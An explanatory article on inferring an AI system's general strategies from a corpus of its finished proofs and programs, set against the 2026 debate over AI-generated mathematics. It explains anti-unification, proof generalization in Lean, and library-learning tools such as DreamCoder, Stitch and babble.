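# Inferring an AI system's general strategy from a corpus of its solutions

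## What does it mean to infer a strategy from solutions?

Inferring a strategy from solutions means working out which general methods are shared by a collection of finished answers, such as proofs or programs. For example, a student who reads twenty worked integrals and notices that half begin with the same substitution has inferred a strategy. The task became pressing in 2026 because AI systems began to prove major theorems faster than mathematicians could study the proofs, and outsiders often had little more than the finished text. Techniques for automating this inference come from logic, programming language research and, more recently, language models.

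### The proofs of 2026 and the complaint about them

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the year's landmarks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In September, OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

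Three days after that announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding; their complaint was not that the proofs were wrong. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories said that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time for "the isolation of new methods and ideas". One signatory, Terence Tao, had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years, as Howlett (2026) recalls in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

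Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that it matters in practice because people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions they need answered, so a machine that only returns answers is less useful than it looks. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He pointed out that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and that a community can interpret an AI's proofs together, as it does with human ones. That seems right, but somebody still has to do the interpreting, and the number of proofs awaiting it is growing.

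In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI maths release* that they fall into 372 families of results, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In a satire, *Why are we even doing all this?*, the physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026) likened the release to Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book, and therefore every proof, but helps nobody. Mathematicians who met at Harvard that month recommended, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries of formal proofs. Building such a library requires separating a method from the problem it first solved, which is the step the medallists found missing.

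### Solutions, strategies and traces in one small example

Suppose a system hands over three solved equations:

- x² + 10x = 39. Add 25 to both sides: (x + 5)² = 64, so x = 3 or x = −13.
- x² + 4x = 21. Add 4 to both sides: (x + 2)² = 25, so x = 3 or x = −7.
- x² + 6x = 16. Add 9 to both sides: (x + 3)² = 25, so x = 2 or x = −8.

Each line is a *solution*, a finished answer with its justification, and together they make up a small *solution corpus*. A reader soon spots the pattern. Take half the number in front of x, square it, and add the result to both sides. For any equation x² + bx = c this gives

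(x + b/2)² = c + (b/2)²

and taking square roots finishes the job. School textbooks call the method completing the square. It is an *algorithm*, a procedure that fixes every step and always comes to an end.

A *strategy* is a looser method that applies to many problems and guides what to do in each, but may leave some choices to the person or program using it. An example is "Rewrite the equation so that the unknown appears only once, then undo the operations around it." It does not specify how to rewrite the equation; completing the square is one way, and there are others for other kinds of equation. This looseness makes it harder to infer a strategy from solutions, because a vague enough strategy fits any corpus.

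An *abstraction* is a named pattern with gaps to fill, which can replace repeated material. Here the obvious candidate is the identity x² + bx + (b/2)² = (x + b/2)², with b as the gap. Once the identity has a name, each solution can use that name and set b to 10, 4 or 6.

Now suppose the system instead tried every whole number from −20 to 20 in each equation, kept the two that worked, and only then wrote the lines above. A log of the 41 trials for each equation would be a *trace*, a record of the work behind a solution. The three solutions contain no sign of these trials.

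### Formal proofs, and how computers store them

A proof in a mathematics paper is written for experts and skips the steps they can fill in. A *formal proof* writes out every step in a symbolic language, using a list of axioms and a fixed set of deduction rules. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of the rules. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which deduces B from the two statements A and "A implies B". *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes all of formal mathematics as one enormous network whose points are provable statements. Each use of a rule links the statements it starts from to the statement it produces. A proof is then a finite piece of the network that starts at the axioms and ends at the theorem.

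A *proof assistant* is software that checks such a proof step by step. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the main ones. Once a proof passes, readers don't need to trust its author, human or machine, about the reasoning. A person must still confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and a proof that passes can still teach its readers nothing.

Almost everyone writes formal proofs with *tactics* instead of one rule at a time. A tactic is a command that turns the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. The tactic `induction` replaces a goal about all natural numbers with two goals, one for zero and one for the step from n to n + 1. In Lean, `ring` closes goals that follow from ordinary algebra, such as (x + 5)² = x² + 10x + 25. A script of tactics reads as a list of moves, but it doesn't necessarily record how the prover thought. A system can find the proof by other means and write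 the script afterward, much as the equation solver did with its tidy lines.

A *lemma* is a proved statement used as a step in proving others. Solving each of the three equations above relies on the lemma "if y² = k², then y = k or y = −k", which needs to be proved only once. Much of what is reusable in mathematics consists of lemmas, but different proofs of the same theorem can use different ones. For one proposition of Euclid, Li and colleagues found that a language model's proof and the traditional proof cite no results in common.

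Computers store programs and formal statements as trees. The equation x² + 10x = 39 has the equals sign at the top, with two branches below it, one for the sum and one for the number 39. The sum branches in turn into x² and 10x. Programmers often write the tree on one line, with each operation placed before the things it acts on:

```
(= (+ (^ x 2) (* 10 x)) 39)
(= (+ (^ x 2) (*  4 x)) 21)
```

A program has the same form, with a function at each branching point and its inputs on the branches below. A proof also has this form, with the theorem at the top, the statements used in the last step to derive it just below, and so on down to axioms. If a proof uses one statement twice, two branches meet at the same point and the tree becomes a graph. Barkeshli and colleagues describe Mathlib, Lean's largest library, as having this graph form.

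Trees matter here because they can be compared exactly. A short program can establish that the two equations in the box have the same shape and differ at only two leaves. Two proofs in English, by contrast, may follow the same method without sharing a sentence.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

We can ask which reusable methods a corpus of solutions contains, and also which procedure the system ran to produce them. The solutions to the three equations use the method of completing the square, but the system produced them by trying 41 whole numbers.

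An answer about methods is valuable in itself, as a *held-out problem* (one kept out of the corpus for testing) can show. Completing the square turns x² + 3x = 1 into (x + 3/2)² = 13/4, so x = (−3 ± √13)/2. The system would fail on this equation because neither root is a whole number, so a reader who extracted the method from the system's own solutions can solve problems that the system cannot. But that reader would be badly wrong to predict that the system will also solve x² + 3x = 1. Success on held-out problems is evidence that a method is good, but not that the system used it, since many different procedures could generally have produced the same outputs.

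Knowing the procedure can be just as unhelpful to someone looking for a method. For example, "It tried all the whole numbers from −20 to 20" describes the search accurately and completely but contains no algebra. A mathematician who wants to prove the next theorem needs methods and can ignore where they came from. But someone deciding whether to rely on the system for new problems, or worried about what it will do in unfamiliar conditions, needs to know the procedure.

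With real corpora, it may be unclear what counts as "the system". First Proof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but held back from publication. *First Proof submissions* describes how OpenAI's staff produced their answers. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and for some attempts they asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. A pattern that recurs in those proofs could therefore come from the model, from ChatGPT or from the preferences of the people choosing. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the pattern as a fact about the model.

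### What an investigator can get hold of

At a minimum, an investigator has the finished solutions. OpenAI's October release, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), is a good example, since many of its proofs come with Lean versions that a program can analyze as trees. But Constantin reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the repository's manuscripts come from the ones on which it made progress. A technique that appears in most of the manuscripts may also have appeared in most of the failures, in which case its frequency is little evidence of when it works. Reading more of the manuscripts would not resolve this.

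Some regularities in the published corpus may come from rewriting rather than from the original proofs. Shortly before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, issued guidelines, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), with separate rules for papers "not yet understood by anybody". The group asked laboratories to have a model, the same one or another, rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper. This helps human readers, but because it may introduce regularities of its own, the original outputs are worth having too. The group strongly encouraged laboratories to release them.

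Traces add the failed attempts and the order in which things happened. Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He began by listing the differences between successive cubes, then took differences of those differences, and noticed that repeated differencing of nth powers ends in the constant n!. The attempt on Fermat failed, so a corpus of finished proofs would have left it out, along with the reusable method of differences. Gowers adds that he reconstructed the story from a few scraps of memory, so it should be read with caution, as should a machine's account of its own work if written afterwards.

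A finished proof can leave out a huge amount of the work that produced it. According to OpenAI figures reported by the Korean journalist Hong Ji-hee (2026) in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협*, the agents in the Navier–Stokes search exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If a printed page holds a thousand tokens, the 166-page proof is roughly one part in 800,000 of that. Some imbalance of this kind is expected because the number of possible statements grows so quickly. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example that starts with k statements and, at each round, joins every pair from the previous round with "and". The count grows roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸, and almost none of the results are worth having.

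Outsiders seldom see a model's actual reasoning traces. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the 722 manuscripts. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), came with "reasoning walkthroughs", but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a model had reconstructed these from traces that OpenAI did not publish. Such a walkthrough may well be the best guide to a proof's ideas, but it is second-hand evidence of how the model searched for the proof.

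An investigator who can choose queries does not depend on the problems in the corpus. To test whether the equation solver completes the square, the investigator can give it x² + 10x = 1200. Completing the square is no harder than before, since it gives (x + 5)² = 1225 = 35² and the roots 30 and −40, but a search from −20 to 20 finds nothing. This one problem distinguishes the two methods better than a thousand extra solutions with small roots would. But the investigator needs access to the system, and the model behind the October manuscripts was not public when they appeared. The advisory group asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models of this kind.

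The deepest access is to the network itself. Its *weights* are the numbers fixed by training, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes from them while processing a particular input. Someone with access to both can alter the computation as well as observe it, which isn't possible by reading solutions or questioning the system. For example, if a network that solves quadratics seems to compute b/2, a researcher can overwrite that value mid-calculation and see whether the answer changes as it would if the network were completing the square.

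Even so, the weights do not contain everything the other kinds of access provide. Thousands of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, and most of their search took place in the messages they sent one another. A researcher with the weights but not the messages could study the network and run the agents again, but would have no record of how they found the proof the first time.

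## How does anti-unification find what two solutions share?

Anti-unification takes two expressions and finds the most specific pattern that both are instances of. Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds developed it independently in 1970. Ayala-Rincón, Dias Lima and colleagues (2026) write in *Anti-Unification Completeness Analysis in PVS* that the original aim was to automate inductive reasoning, the step from particular cases to a general rule. Anti-unification works on trees, so it applies to equations, programs and formal proofs.

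### Patterns and the order between them

A pattern is an expression in which variables mark the gaps. A *substitution* assigns an expression to each variable, which replaces every occurrence of that variable. Applying a substitution to a pattern produces an *instance* of the pattern. For example, the substitution x ↦ 3 turns the pattern `(+ (* x x) 1)` into the instance `(+ (* 3 3) 1)`, which is 3 × 3 + 1 with each operator written before its operands.

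One pattern is *more general than* another if some substitution turns it into the other. So `(+ (* x y) 1)` is more general than `(+ (* x x) 1)`, because y ↦ x does the job. No substitution works in the opposite direction, since the two x's would have to become different things. Here are five patterns that all have both `(+ (* 3 3) 1)` and `(+ (* 5 5) 1)` as instances, from the most general to the most specific:

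```
x    (+ x y)    (+ x 1)    (+ (* x y) 1)    (+ (* x x) 1)
```

The last one is the *least general generalization*: it covers both expressions, and every other pattern that covers both is more general. Two ordinary expressions always have a least general generalization, and it is unique apart from variable names, as Cerna and Kutsia (2023) explain in their survey *Anti-unification and Generalization*.

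### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm walks down both trees at once, starting at the top.

1. If the two symbols match, copy the symbol into the pattern and compare the branches below it in pairs.
2. If they differ, put a variable in the pattern and record the mismatched pair.
3. If the same pair has already come up, in the same order, reuse its variable.

On the two expressions above, it runs as follows:

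| First expression | Second expression | What goes into the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | + |
| * | * | * |
| 3 | 5 | a new variable, x |
| 3 | 5 | x again |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result is `(+ (* x x) 1)`, a square plus one. Without step 3, it would be `(+ (* x y) 1)`, any product plus one.

No pattern that covers both expressions is more specific than the algorithm's output. Let h be any pattern that covers both. Wherever h has a symbol, both expressions have that symbol, so the algorithm copied it. Wherever h has a variable, each expression has some piece in that place, and the algorithm built a small pattern from the two pieces. If a variable occurs twice in h, the same two pieces occur in both places, and step 3 ensures that they produce the same small pattern both times. Replacing each variable of h with its small pattern therefore gives the algorithm's output, so h is either more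 general than the output or equal to it.

That argument is short, but Ayala-Rincón and colleagues needed a whole paper to carry out a proof of this kind in the proof assistant PVS. They also proved that the output covers both inputs, and more than 90% of the work on that proof went into two cases that look trivial: identical leaves and repeated mismatches.

Ayala-Rincón and colleagues also point out that anti-unification never fails. Unification, the opposite task of making two expressions identical by filling in their variables, is often impossible. But anti-unification can always return a bare variable x, which covers any two expressions. Getting a pattern back is therefore no evidence that two solutions have anything in common, and an investigator has to look at how much structure the pattern keeps.

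### What more examples do to a pattern

The algorithm can compare three trees just as it compares two. If the third expression is `(+ (* 2 4) 1)`, the left factors are 3, 5 and 2, and the right factors are 3, 5 and 4. These are different mismatches, so the algorithm gives them different variables, and the pattern weakens to `(+ (* x y) 1)`.

Adding an example can make the pattern more general but never more specific. If 999 solutions in a corpus contain a square plus one and the thousandth contains some other product plus one, the pattern for all thousand is only a product plus one. A person or another program therefore has to group the solutions before anti-unification can find much.

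Weakening can also be an improvement. Recall the first two solved equations from the previous section, x² + 10x = 39 and x² + 4x = 21. Anti-unifying the complete solutions gives this, with x as the equation's own unknown and the letters p to u as gaps:

- x² + px = q. Add r to both sides: (x + s)² = t, so x = 3 or x = u.

The pattern includes the root 3 because both equations happen to have it. The third equation, x² + 6x = 16, has roots 2 and −8, so adding it to the comparison turns the 3 into a gap.

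But adding more examples will not fix the pattern's other fault, which is that it treats p, r and s as unrelated. Completing the square means choosing r = (p/2)² and s = p/2, but the solutions show only the calculated values of r, 25 and 4. If they had shown (10/2)² and (4/2)² instead, the mismatch between 10 and 4 would have recurred, and step 3 would have put (p/2)² in the right place. The pattern that anti-unification finds therefore depends heavily on how much of the working a solver includes in the solution.

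### Equal expressions that look different

Suppose the system had written its second expression as `(+ 1 (* 5 5))`. The value is the same, but the algorithm now compares `(* 3 3)` with `1` and `1` with `(* 5 5)`. Neither pair matches, so only `(+ x y)` remains.

Anti-unification *modulo equations* deals with this. The user supplies a list of equations, such as a + b = b + a, and a pattern now covers an expression if some substitution makes the two equal under those equations. To handle a + b = b + a, the algorithm compares the branches of each + in both orders and discards any result that is more general than another. This recovers the pattern `(+ (* x x) 1)`. The library-learning system babble uses this method to compress programs.

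The drawback is that there may no longer be a single best pattern. The table combines examples from Cerna and Kutsia's survey and from slides by Cerna (2024), *Anti-unification*. Here, a and b are fixed symbols, and x and y are gaps.

| Equations allowed | Expressions compared | Most specific patterns |
|---|---|---|
| order and grouping of a sum don't matter | a + a + b and a + b + b | two: x + x + y and a + b + x |
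| f(x, x) = x | f(a, b) and f(b, a) | infinitely many |
| x + 0 = x and x × 1 = x | 0 and 1 | no minimal set exists |

For the sums, x + x + y describes two copies of one thing and one of another, while a + b + x describes an a, a b and something else. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is an instance of the other. Sorting every sum alphabetically and then running the 1970 algorithm takes less computation, but it finds only a + b + x. The number of most specific patterns can grow exponentially with the size of the sums.

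The problem is worse for 0 and 1. Any complete list of patterns contains one that is strictly more specific than another, so no complete list is free of redundancy. Cerna and Kutsia report that finite complete lists exist again if each variable may occur only once in a pattern, but that restriction would also rule out `(* x x)`, the square in the original example. Cerna wonders whether most of the patterns in these enormous sets are useful, and lists ways to prune them, such as keeping only the most promising candidates at each step. Pruning makes the computation manageable but removes the guarantee that no better pattern exists.

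### Gaps that stand for functions

In the patterns so far, a gap replaces a whole branch of the tree. This loses information when two solutions differ higher in the tree than where they match. *Generalization at Higher Types* (Hasker and Reddy, 1992) gives the example of changing a formula A to "A and B". The top symbols differ, so the pattern is a single gap, x, even though both formulas contain all of A.

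*Higher-order* anti-unification allows a gap to stand for a function. The pattern for Hasker and Reddy's formulas can then be F(A), where F either returns its input unchanged or adds "and B" to it. This helps when inferring strategies, because two solutions may well do different things to the same inputs.

Again there can be several answers. If sqr means squaring, then sqr(2) and sqr(sqr(2)) have two equally specific patterns:

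- F(sqr(2)), where F does nothing in one case and squares in the other. The additional squaring is on the outside.
- sqr(G(2)), where G does the same. The additional squaring is on the inside.

Without restrictions, there may be no most specific pattern. Cerna and Buran (2022) prove this in *One or Nothing* with two functions of x and y, one returning f(x) and the other f(y). A simple pattern that covers both is f(Z(x, y)), where Z returns one of its two inputs. But f(Z(Z(x, y), Z(x, y))) also covers both, because the two inner Zs return the same input and the outer Z then returns it again. This longer pattern counts as more specific because a substitution for Z in the shorter one produces it. The nesting can continue forever, so there is always a more specific pattern, even though the longer patterns are no more informative.

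Researchers avoid the problem by restricting the patterns. Cerna and Kutsia describe a version that forbids gaps inside gaps and keeps shared symbols as close to the top as possible. This gives a unique answer, in time that grows linearly or cubically with the size of the expressions, depending on what inputs the gaps may take. In the example above, it would choose sqr(G(2)) by convention, without evidence about which squaring was added. The fastest variant lets a gap take only the inputs of the surrounding function. Hasker and Reddy object that such a restriction gives nearly the same results as ordinary anti-unification, so the connection between A and "A and B" is lost again.

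*Higher-Order Equational Pattern Anti-Unification* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2018) combines the two extensions and shows that the restricted function gaps still have finitely many most specific patterns when order and grouping don't matter. But formal proofs need a richer language than the one used in any of these results, and Cerna and Buran conclude that work on generalizing proofs will have to move to such languages instead of extending the existing framework.

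### Generalizing a single proof

A single solution can be enough to generalize from if it comes with a proof, because the proof shows which properties of the numbers it relies on. For example, √17 + 17 is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of whole numbers. From this theorem and a second one about √19 + 19, anti-unification would produce the pattern √x + x, which requires both numbers to be the same and omits that 17 and 19 are prime. The proof for √17 + 17 uses three facts: the square root of a prime is irrational, 17 is an integer and so rational, and an irrational plus a rational is irrational. The same proof therefore works for √p + n, where p is any prime and n is any whole number.

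Olivier Pons published an algorithm in 2000 that generalizes proofs in this way for the proof assistant Rocq. It replaces every occurrence of a chosen constant by the same variable and turns the lemmas about that constant into assumptions. For this theorem, it would give "√p + p is irrational for every prime p". The Lean tactic that Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers present in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* (2025) extends Pons's method and gives a stronger theorem: √p + n is irrational for every prime p and every whole number n. (Their comparison comes from a close reading of Pons's paper, and they did not run his program.)

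The Lean tactic starts by replacing each 17 in the proof with a separate placeholder. Where the proof cites the library lemma that 17 is prime, the tactic substitutes an assumption that some placeholder is prime. Lean's type checker then compares what each part of the altered proof establishes with what the next part requires. The theorem about square roots of primes requires the number under the root to be the one assumed prime, so these two placeholders must be equal. The number outside the root need not equal them. Finally, the tactic turns the remaining placeholders into variables, and Lean infers the theorem that the new proof establishes.

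Another example is the statement that there are 3³ functions from a set of size 3 to a set of size 3. The same procedure finds that the four 3s play two roles, and returns the theorem that there are nᵐ functions from a set of size m to a set of size n.

Constants can also depend on one another. If two sets have 2 elements each, their union has at most 4, and replacing the 2s with m and n makes the proof fail unless the 4 becomes m + n. The tactic finds such links with anti-unification. In a proof about graphs with four vertices, generalizing 4 to n may leave a step that should prove "degree(v) = 3" but now proves "degree(v) = n − 1". Comparing the two statements isolates the mismatch between 3 and n − 1, so the tactic generalizes the 3 as well. The pattern for completing the square lacked this kind of link.

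Some assumptions are harder to spot because no lemma in the proof mentions the constant. Gandhi and colleagues use the example of the theorem that 1 < 3ⁿ for every natural number n other than 0, which is proved by raising both sides of 1 < 3 to the power n. Their Lean proof gets 1 < 3 from a general lemma, 1 < a + 2, by setting a to 1. Pons's method looks for the constant in the statements of lemmas, so it would not find the 3. The newer tactic checks what every part of the proof establishes, so it finds 1 < 3 and makes it an assumption. The resulting theorem is that 1 < mⁿ whenever 1 < m and n is not 0.

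Constants don't have to be numbers. From a proof that a + b = a + c implies b = c for integers, the tactic can generalize addition, zero and negation. The resulting theorem holds for any set with an associative operation, a left identity and left inverses, and the tactic needs no built-in knowledge of such structures to produce it. The tactic also generalizes Bézout's theorem, that the greatest common divisor of two integers x and y can be written as hx + ky with integers h and k. University courses extend this theorem to structures called Euclidean domains. The tactic instead produces a long list of conditions describing a weaker, more artificial structure, and the paper acknowledges that the list is "not 100% natural".

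### Where proof generalization stops

Different proofs of one theorem lead to different generalizations. One proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that 2 is prime, and it generalizes to the square roots of all primes. Another counts how often 2 occurs in the prime factorizations of a² and 2b², and it generalizes further, to the square root of every whole number that is not a perfect square. A system that happened to write a clumsier proof would therefore appear to have a narrower method.

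A bad choice of proof can produce a generalization that covers only the original case. A common proof that √2 is irrational writes odd numbers as 2r − 1. Mechanically replacing 2 with n then requires every number not divisible by n to have the form nr − 1, which is true only for n = 2 among n greater than 1. A mathematician would ask what the condition was for and replace it with a weaker one.

As in the quadratics, calculation removes information the tactic needs. If a Lean proof shows that 2 × 3 is even by computing 6 and noting that 6 is even, the stored proof no longer contains a 3 to generalize. The tactic can also fail when two expressions that Lean treats as equal by definition stop being so after generalization. It then reports an error and returns nothing. Lean checks every generalized proof, so the tactic never returns a false theorem.

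The tactic works on one proof at a time. Gandhi and colleagues suggest starting from two proofs, such as those of Bézout's theorem for integers and for polynomials, and looking for something like their least general generalization. They think this might yield exactly the definition of a Euclidean domain, but they haven't tried it.

### Why a pattern is not yet a strategy

Unlike a strategy, a pattern doesn't specify when to use a method. Suppose we had the correct pattern for completing the square, with r = (p/2)² and s = p/2. It matches x² + 10x = 0, but factoring the equation as x(x + 10) = 0 gives the roots faster. A match shows only that a method can be applied, and a pattern as loose as `(+ (* x y) 1)` matches nearly everywhere.

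Proof generalization adds assumptions such as "p is prime", which are conditions for the theorem to be true, but someone stuck on a new problem needs to know when the theorem is likely to help. Finished solutions contain little evidence about this because they omit failed attempts.

In both proof tools described here, a person supplies the missing judgment. Hasker and Reddy wanted to replay an old proof after a slight change to the theorem, so the user already knew the two theorems were alike. The user of the Lean tactic picks the theorem and names the constant to generalize.

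## How does library learning turn a corpus of programs into reusable functions?

Library learning finds functions that make a whole corpus of programs shorter when the programs call them. It searches every piece of every program for shared patterns worth turning into functions. Anti-unification compares only the expressions it is given, so a person first has to notice that two solutions are alike. Most library-learning research uses small programs that edit lists or draw pictures, but the same search works on anything a computer stores as a tree, including formal proofs.

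### How much a function saves

Suppose a corpus contains n programs, and each one squares a number and adds one:

```
(+ (* 3 3) 1)
(+ (* 5 5) 1)
(+ (* 8 8) 1)
```

Each program has five nodes (the plus, the times, the number twice and the 1), so a corpus of n programs has 5n nodes. If we define f(x) = `(+ (* x x) 1)`, the definition takes five nodes and each program shrinks to a call such as `(f 3)`, which takes two. The total is then 5 + 2n nodes.

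| Programs | Nodes without f | Nodes with f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 11 |
| 100 | 500 | 205 |

The function makes a corpus of one program longer, and it pays for itself from the second program on. In general, the aim is to choose the library L that minimizes

size of L + size of the corpus rewritten with L

Without the first term, the best library would store every program in the corpus as its own function, reducing each program to a single node. Because of this term, a function is only worth adding if it captures a lot of structure that recurs in many places.

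This objective handles exceptions better than anti-unification. In the previous section, one exception among a thousand programs weakened the shared pattern from a square plus one to any product plus one. A library learner can keep f and leave the exception unchanged, for a total of 2,008 nodes. A function for any product plus one would cover all thousand programs, but each call would need two inputs, which would bring the total to 3,005 nodes.

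The objective is an instance of *minimum description length*, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down together with the data. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p, so a message with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Finding the shortest description therefore means finding the most probable combination of library and programs. Counting nodes is a simplified version in which every node takes the same number of bits.

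### DreamCoder: solve, compress, train

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, presented a system that writes its own corpus and learns a library from it. Each task consists of examples. One task might pair "Alan Turing" with "A.T.", and the system has to find a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." DreamCoder repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with the most probable ones.
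2. It adds functions to the library that shorten the solutions it has found.
3. It trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which functions the solution will need. The training data are past solutions and random programs built from the library.

The system can then use the library to solve harder tasks, and the next round of compression draws on those solutions. On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder learned a function that filters a list, used it to define the maximum of a list, used that to define the nth largest element, and used that to sort. The sorting program makes five function calls, but it makes 32 when written with only the functions DreamCoder started with. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find the longer version.

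Some programs share structure that appears only after they are rewritten. Suppose one program doubles every element of a list and another subtracts one from every element. Both apply an operation to each element, a pattern programmers call `map`, but neither contains `map` as a separate piece. DreamCoder can rewrite x + x as "the doubling function applied to x", and x − 1 as "the subtract-one function applied to x". The two programs then differ only in which function they apply, and the part they share is `map`. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these programs, but DreamCoder stores all of them in a structure of about a million nodes by keeping only one copy of each piece they share.

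On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterward, with ten minutes for each problem. To measure how much compression contributes to such gains, Ellis and colleagues also built versions that stored whole solutions as new functions without compressing them. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. So compression helps solve new problems, at least in a system that also trains a network to choose among the functions.

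### Stitch: search for the function directly

Storing so many rewritten programs takes a lot of memory, and DreamCoder could handle only small corpora of short programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, a tool that skips the rewriting. It starts with a blank, which matches any expression, and fills it in one symbol at a time.

Adding a fourth program, `(- 9 4)`, to the three square-plus-one programs above shows how Stitch narrows its search. The partial function `(+ ? ?)` matches three programs of five nodes each. Filling in a blank can't add matches, so no function of this form can save more than 15 nodes. The partial function `(- ? ?)` matches only `(- 9 4)`, which has three nodes, so no function of that form can save more than 3. Once the search has found f, which saves 15 − 11 = 4 nodes, Stitch can discard every function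 that begins with a minus sign without examining them.

This pruning never discards the best function, so a completed search finds it. (Another pruning rule can miss a slightly better function in rare cases, though this never changed the result in the developers' preliminary tests.) Stitch then rewrites the corpus with the new function and searches again. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so ten rounds may not produce the best library of ten functions.

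On DreamCoder's own benchmarks, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, used less than a hundredth of the memory and usually compressed the programs at least as well. Bowers and colleagues also tried eight larger collections, each with 250 programs that draw objects or plan block towers. DreamCoder found no functions in any of them, even with hours of computing time and 256 GB of memory. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of each collection in 77 seconds or less on average. Rewriting the remaining 20% with those functions shrank the programs by factors of 2.55 (castles) to 11.57 (nuts and bolts). The training programs in the same two collections shrank by factors of 2.57 and 12.00, so the functions worked almost as well on programs Stitch hadn't seen.

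These figures somewhat overstate how well library learning works, because the designers deliberately built layers of shared structure into the collections. The held-out programs were also already written, so compressing them shows only that a library describes new solutions well. DreamCoder's held-out tasks provide stronger evidence because the system had to find the solutions.

Stitch is fast, but it compares programs as written, so it can miss functions such as `filter` that take another function as input. In a test with five such functions, DreamCoder took about two and a half days to find them all. A version of Stitch that first applied one step of DreamCoder's rewriting found them in 51 minutes.

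### How e-graphs recover a hidden pattern

Stitch also misses patterns that differ only in order, such as the square plus one in the previous section's pair, `(+ (* 3 3) 1)` and `(+ 1 (* 5 5))`. Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *BABBLE*, solved this problem with an *e-graph*, a data structure that stores equal expressions in groups. Inside an e-graph, an operation points to groups instead of to particular expressions. The second expression starts out as four groups:

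```
group a:  1
group b:  5
group c:  (* b b)
group d:  (+ a c)
```

Given the equation x + y = y + x, their tool, babble, adds the reordered version to group d without copying anything inside it:

```
group d:  (+ a c)   (+ c a)
```

Babble treats the first expression the same way. It then anti-unifies the two groups by comparing each expression in one with each expression in the other. One pairing gives `(+ (* x x) 1)`, the pattern that the reordering had hidden. Another gives the reversed form, `(+ 1 (* x x))`, which babble drops because it would save nothing extra.

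An e-graph can store an infinite family of equivalent programs as a loop, using a group that contains itself. In programs that draw shapes, for example, any figure F equals F scaled by 1, which equals F scaled by 1 twice, and so on. Cao and colleagues show why scaling by 1 is useful, using a corpus that includes an octagon scaled by 2 and a hexagon with no scaling. If babble treats the hexagon as scaled by 1, a single function for scaled polygons covers both.

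The original dataset explicitly included some of these scalings by 1. With them, the example corpus had 208 nodes, and a learner that compares programs as written could compress it to 72. Without them, the corpus had 196 nodes, but the same kind of learner could compress it only to 81. With the equation, babble reached 72 in both cases. Cao and colleagues suspect the scalings were there because somebody had generated the programs from a ready-made "scaled polygon" function. If so, deleting the scalings removed a clue to how the programs were made.

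The equations helped in all four of the large drawing collections. The table gives the factor by which babble shrank each one.

| Collection | Nodes at the start | Without equations | With equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 9.23 | 10.90 |
| Vehicles | 35,427 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Furniture | 42,936 | 4.07 | 4.56 |

Each run took between 18 seconds and a little over two minutes. On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Babble picks several functions together, while Stitch picks one at a time. But babble can't guarantee the best result, because it keeps only the most promising combinations as it searches.

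Because babble generates its candidates from pairs of expressions, it can also miss a pattern that can be found only by comparing more than two. From f(a + a), f(a + c) and f(c + c), the pairs give f(a + x), f(x + x) and f(x + c). Each of these matches two of the three expressions, but babble never generates f(x + y), which matches all three. Cao and colleagues consider such cases contrived and expect them to disappear in a larger and more varied corpus.

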